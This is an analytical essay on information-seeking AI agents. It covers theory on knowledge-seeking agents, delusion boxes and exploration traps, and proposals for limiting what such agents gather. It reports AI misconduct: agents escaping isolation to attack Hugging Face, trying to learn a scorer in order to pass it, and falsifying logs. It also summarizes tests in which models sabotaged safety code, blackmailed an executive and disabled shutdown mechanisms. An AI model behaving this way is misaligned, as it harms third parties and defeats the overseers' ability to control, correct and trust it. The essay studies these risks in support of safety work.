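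Experiments by Schmied and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues showed that reward training can make a model more or less inclined to gather data. Such training can also affect behaviour well outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. The same rewards thus had different effects depending on what the prompt had led the model to associate with cheating.

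The stability of a model's preferences is harder to establish. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models' answers fitted a single ranking more closely. However, the models had to pick one outcome each time, so consistent answers don't prove that a model would act on them. Many of the models had also learned from both text and reward, so the two influences are difficult to separate.

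Once the model is trained, a user can give it a goal in a sentence, such as "deliver the parcel and stay out of flooded streets". A robot steered by the model can then avoid floodwater on its first day, even if it receives no reward signal and has never been in a flood. The sentence specifies the goal, but it works only because training has already made the model likely to follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text might respond with a list of other delivery rules.

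## What data-seeking agents do

A user could also give a machine the goal of finding out as much as it can. Most of the systems described so far seek data alongside something else, such as food, points or deliveries, so it is hard to tell which behavior comes from seeking data. Theorists have therefore studied an idealized agent whose only goal is to gain knowledge.

### An agent whose only goal is knowledge

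*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced a knowledge-seeking agent that needs neither a teacher nor rewards. It starts with one hypothesis for every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the actions it expects to rule out the most hypotheses, whereas AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner, uses the same starting hypotheses to collect reward.

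Suppose eight programs are left and all are equally likely. One experiment would show which half of the eight contains the right program, so it always leaves four. Another would test a single program, leaving one an eighth of the time and seven otherwise, or 6.25 on average. The agent chooses the experiment that splits the programs evenly, like a good player of twenty questions.

In a world without chance, the agent can seek surprises because a surprising observation always rules out many programs. This strategy fails when chance is involved, since a surprising observation may then rule out few programs. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever, which is the noisy-television problem again. *AIXIjs* (2017) showed this in a small grid world, where two agents that sought improbable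 observations stopped exploring and watched a source of random noise next to their starting point.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected the fault with an agent that seeks information gain instead of surprise. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two theories about a building, and both predict that a screen will show one of 1,000 patterns at random, each with a probability of 0.001. Because both theories give every pattern the same probability, the odds between them stay even whichever one appears, so the agent has no reason to watch. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seeking surprise and seeking information gain are the same when nothing in the environment is random.

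Orseau and colleagues prove that the improved agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. They also show that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, presumably because it could learn little more there, but it can avoid only the traps its beliefs let it foresee. No computer can work through every possible program, so nobody could build this agent exactly, and experiments use short lists of hypotheses instead.

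### A device that falsifies the agent's inputs

A machine that can alter its own inputs may prefer pleasing false inputs to accurate ones. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four ideal agents, each with a "delusion box" between the world and its sensors. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

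| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as success, as soon as possible | Shows itself the shortest series that counts |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions | Replaces the world with something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out hypotheses | Avoids constant use |

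The agents aren't certain at first that the box exists. If *r* is the average reward the reinforcement learner expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds

> 1/(2 − *r*)

For an average reward of 0.5, that is two thirds. The goal-seeker needs much less evidence because each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work takes 10 steps and the box can fake success in 3, the goal-seeker will use the box at any probability above 1 in 128.

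The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it would be watching the output of its own program, from which it could learn nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They offer arguments for this result, not full proofs, and they used the version of the agent that noise can capture. Orseau later said that this attraction to noise could be called a form of self-delusion.

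In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agents' code. The reinforcement learner can already give itself full reward, so it only has to keep its code intact. Under certain simple conditions, it behaves optimally by acting exactly like an agent built only to survive. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because a damaged agent learns less. But survival alone doesn't meet its goal, so it keeps studying the world, though somewhat more cautiously.

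Ring and Orseau count the knowledge-seeker as a success because it behaves as its designers intended, which is a narrow standard. The agent seeks knowledge about the world, but its goal doesn't distinguish between studying a city and taking it apart to see how it works.

Other goals may also be protected from the box. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the world. A delivery robot built this way would want parcels to arrive, as judged by its best model, which includes the fact that the box is showing it a film. Such an agent has a strong instrumental reason to gather data, because it can pursue its goal only as well as its model allows. Hibbard gives the example of a bad model that mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer.

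### Exploring until something goes wrong

Most theories of reinforcement learning assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption.

Their theorem concerns "asymptotically optimal" agents. The expected reward of such an agent must eventually approach the best possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as anything could from inside the pit. The requirement is weak in that respect, but it must hold in every computable environment, including very strange ones.

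Suppose a robot has pulled a lever 1,000 times without reward. In some computable world consistent with everything it has seen, the next pull brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never pulls the lever again, it will perform badly forever in that world. To avoid this, it must pull the lever again, and the same argument applies after every further failure. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent must try every computable course of action, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

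Some of those courses of action may be fatal. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. So either something destroys the agent or it permanently loses any recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world could hardly do much without having that ability.

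The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, which the paper calls "No Heaven": the agent can't reach a state in which it receives nearly maximal reward forever. Such a state could give the agent a reason to stop searching. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. One example is the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

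The theorem doesn't cover an agent that gathers data only when the expected gain is worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 may never give a reward, or it may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. The agent considers these possibilities equally likely and believes that if the rewards start, they will probably start early. It values reward at each step 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop.

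An asymptotically optimal agent can't accept the risk of missing a large reward because it stopped exploring. One of the paper's authors had a similar worry as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Letting a mentor explore

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, either a person or another machine. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information by watching the mentor act. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs.

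Under certain conditions, Mentee eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a limited amount to learn. The proof assumes that the mentor's actual way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers from the start.

The test took place on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares contained a dispenser that usually gave 1 point, and others a trap that deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher on average over 20 runs than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

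Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the guarantee doesn't cover what Mentee does on its own. It could wrongly conclude that an untested action would earn it reward, and destroy itself by trying it. Cohen and colleagues say that a mentor who can recognize dangerous actions in time should simply block them. They think Mentee is more useful where a mentor would never take a complicated and dangerous series of actions, but might not recognize the danger if a machine proposed them.

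### Would a curious machine keep people around?

The formal results mostly concern what happens to the agent, but the best-known public argument for a curious machine is about its effect on people. Elon Musk founded the company xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. He presented this as an approach to safety, arguing that a machine with that aim would be on humanity's side because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them.

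Soares replies to arguments of this kind in a footnote to his post distinguishing curious behaviour from a drive for curiosity. He says keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy such a drive.

An agent that seeks surprise would find random noise more rewarding than people. An agent that seeks information gain would study people, but its interest would fall as its predictions improved. Suppose it learns 100 units of information about humanity in the first year and half as much in each later year, while the land and energy that people use would yield 10 units a year if used for telescopes. By the fifth year, studying people would yield only 6.25 units, and the agent should switch to telescopes.

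A defender of Musk's argument could answer that people keep writing books and changing their institutions, so the yield may never fall that low. Extinction is also irreversible, so an agent that can't foresee its later questions has a reason to preserve a source it can't recreate, just as the delivery robot would keep a useful map of an unfamiliar district.

This is a fair answer to the claim that a curious agent would certainly get rid of people, but it doesn't show that people would live well. The agent could keep a small population in a laboratory and rely on recordings for the rest. It might also learn more from cruel experiments than from leaving people alone. People who call humanity interesting usually mean more than that it is hard to predict, so a designer who wanted the machine to share that attitude would have to build in more than curiosity.

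### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to know

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about data gathering by real systems. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into software through specified weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

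METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a wish to steal answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the final answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check their records and fail them for using the wrong method. They hoped that other records of the test at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

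This closely fits the account of information as a means. The agents sought facts about a particular obstacle, and those facts could have changed what they did next. But as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents were trying to get past, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The information seemed valuable to them only because they mistakenly believed the check existed.

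Activity around the attack dropped sharply after the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. An agent that gathers data only as a means to another goal should stop at that point, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, so the drop is weak evidence that the agents gathered data this way.

It is also unclear from the incident whether the agents were seeking data or following instructions. Their original instructions allowed only the specified method, but once they found each other, they received requests and assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions too. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents carried out experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only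 to pass its own test. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain training tasks, which may partly explain this.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Its staff had six days on site and over a thousand very long records, so they left much of the reading to AI agents whose judgment they describe as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Some records were incomplete, and about 7% contained entries falsified by the agents under investigation. METR couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents it was investigating, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

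An agent's written reasoning may also misdescribe its motives. In Akke and colleagues' laboratory tasks, models regularly wrote about exploring and then chose experiments with predictable results. METR's conclusion is probably the best available reading of the incident, but it is based largely on what the agents wrote.

### Tests of instrumental goals in language models

Controlled tests should be able to separate motives that occur together in real incidents, but the best-known tests are about self-preservation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

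The models used information to protect themselves, but they didn't have to look for it, because the emails about the affair reached them as part of their ordinary work. The test therefore shows what models may do with a secret they already have, but gives little evidence about whether they would search for one.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In more than 100,000 trials, some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, in one condition 97% of the time, despite instructions not to interfere. The experiment doesn't show whether these models wanted to keep running or were trying to follow their other instruction, which was to finish the task. It also doesn't measure data gathering.

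Some experiments on exploration come closer. Ye and colleagues measured how much of a simulated world models discovered when they had no other task, but the models had been assigned to explore. Engländer and colleagues planted useful information that nobody had told the models to look for, and the models often ignored it. That counts against a strong general drive to gather data, at least in those models.

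A better test would compare useful data with useless data, as in the example of the robot and the closed ring road. It would also vary the instructions, so that the model is asked to get the data in some runs, forbidden to get them in others, and told nothing about them in the rest. If a model looks for the data only when asked, following instructions is enough to explain its behavior. None of the tests described here includes all of these conditions.

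### Limiting what a machine gathers

Fourie (2025) argues in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems* that people should manage and direct such goals instead of trying to eliminate them. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiments, but it suits data gathering well, because a machine that gathered no data would be useless. Which limit on data gathering works depends on why the machine is doing it.

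If data are only a means to the delivery robot's goal, a charge of 1.2 per reading would stop it from using the 80% road sensor, which was worth 1. It is much harder to deter the robot from seeking a fact that stays useful. If a single question reveals something worth 1 on each of the next 1,000 trips, the same charge won't stop the robot from asking. A machine with a curiosity bonus will also keep asking until the charge exceeds the bonus plus the data's other value to it. Charging for one source also makes any source without a charge more attractive, including a forbidden one.

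Designers can narrow a machine's access to data by blocking sources, which works whatever the machine's motive, provided the block holds. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they all used the same service for installing software and found that they could leave messages there. Designers therefore have to consider every channel that can carry information, including those built for another purpose. Cohen and colleagues list related methods that limit actions instead of sources, such as letting a machine take only actions that it can probably undo, or visit only states similar to those it already knows.

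**A stopping rule.** Suppose a machine is working on a problem that has an even chance of having a solution. If a solution exists, each hour of searching has a 20% chance of finding it. An hour of searching uses resources worth 0.6, and a solution is worth 10. After three failed hours, the chance that a solution exists has fallen to 34%, so the next hour is worth 10 × 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.68, and the machine should continue. After four failed hours, another hour is worth only 0.58, so it should stop. If a solution were worth 100, the machine should search for up to 16 hours.

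High rewards for success make an agent search longer for something that may not exist. METR says that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. A designer can reduce this pressure by giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, or by setting a fixed limit on time and requests. A fixed limit also works on a machine that seeks data for its own sake, as long as the machine can't change the limit.

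When developers train a language model with rewards, they often penalize it for behaving too differently from an earlier version that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not control a very capable agent. A predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to many actions, including bad ones, so the agent may be able to choose a bad action without a large penalty. Gathering data often leads a machine into unfamiliar situations, where this kind of limit is weakest.

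*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that doesn't act in the world. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include a measure of uncertainty in their output. More data would improve the system's answers, but the system wouldn't try to get more because it would have no goals to pursue in the world. It could also help control other machines by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

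People would then decide what to observe, and the system could tell them which experiment would be most informative. Relying on people is slower than letting a machine run its own experiments, so users would be tempted to connect the system to a laboratory and have software carry out its recommendations. The combined system would then choose its actions by how much it expects to learn, much like the agent that Orseau and colleagues described, even though the part that answers questions had no goal of its own.
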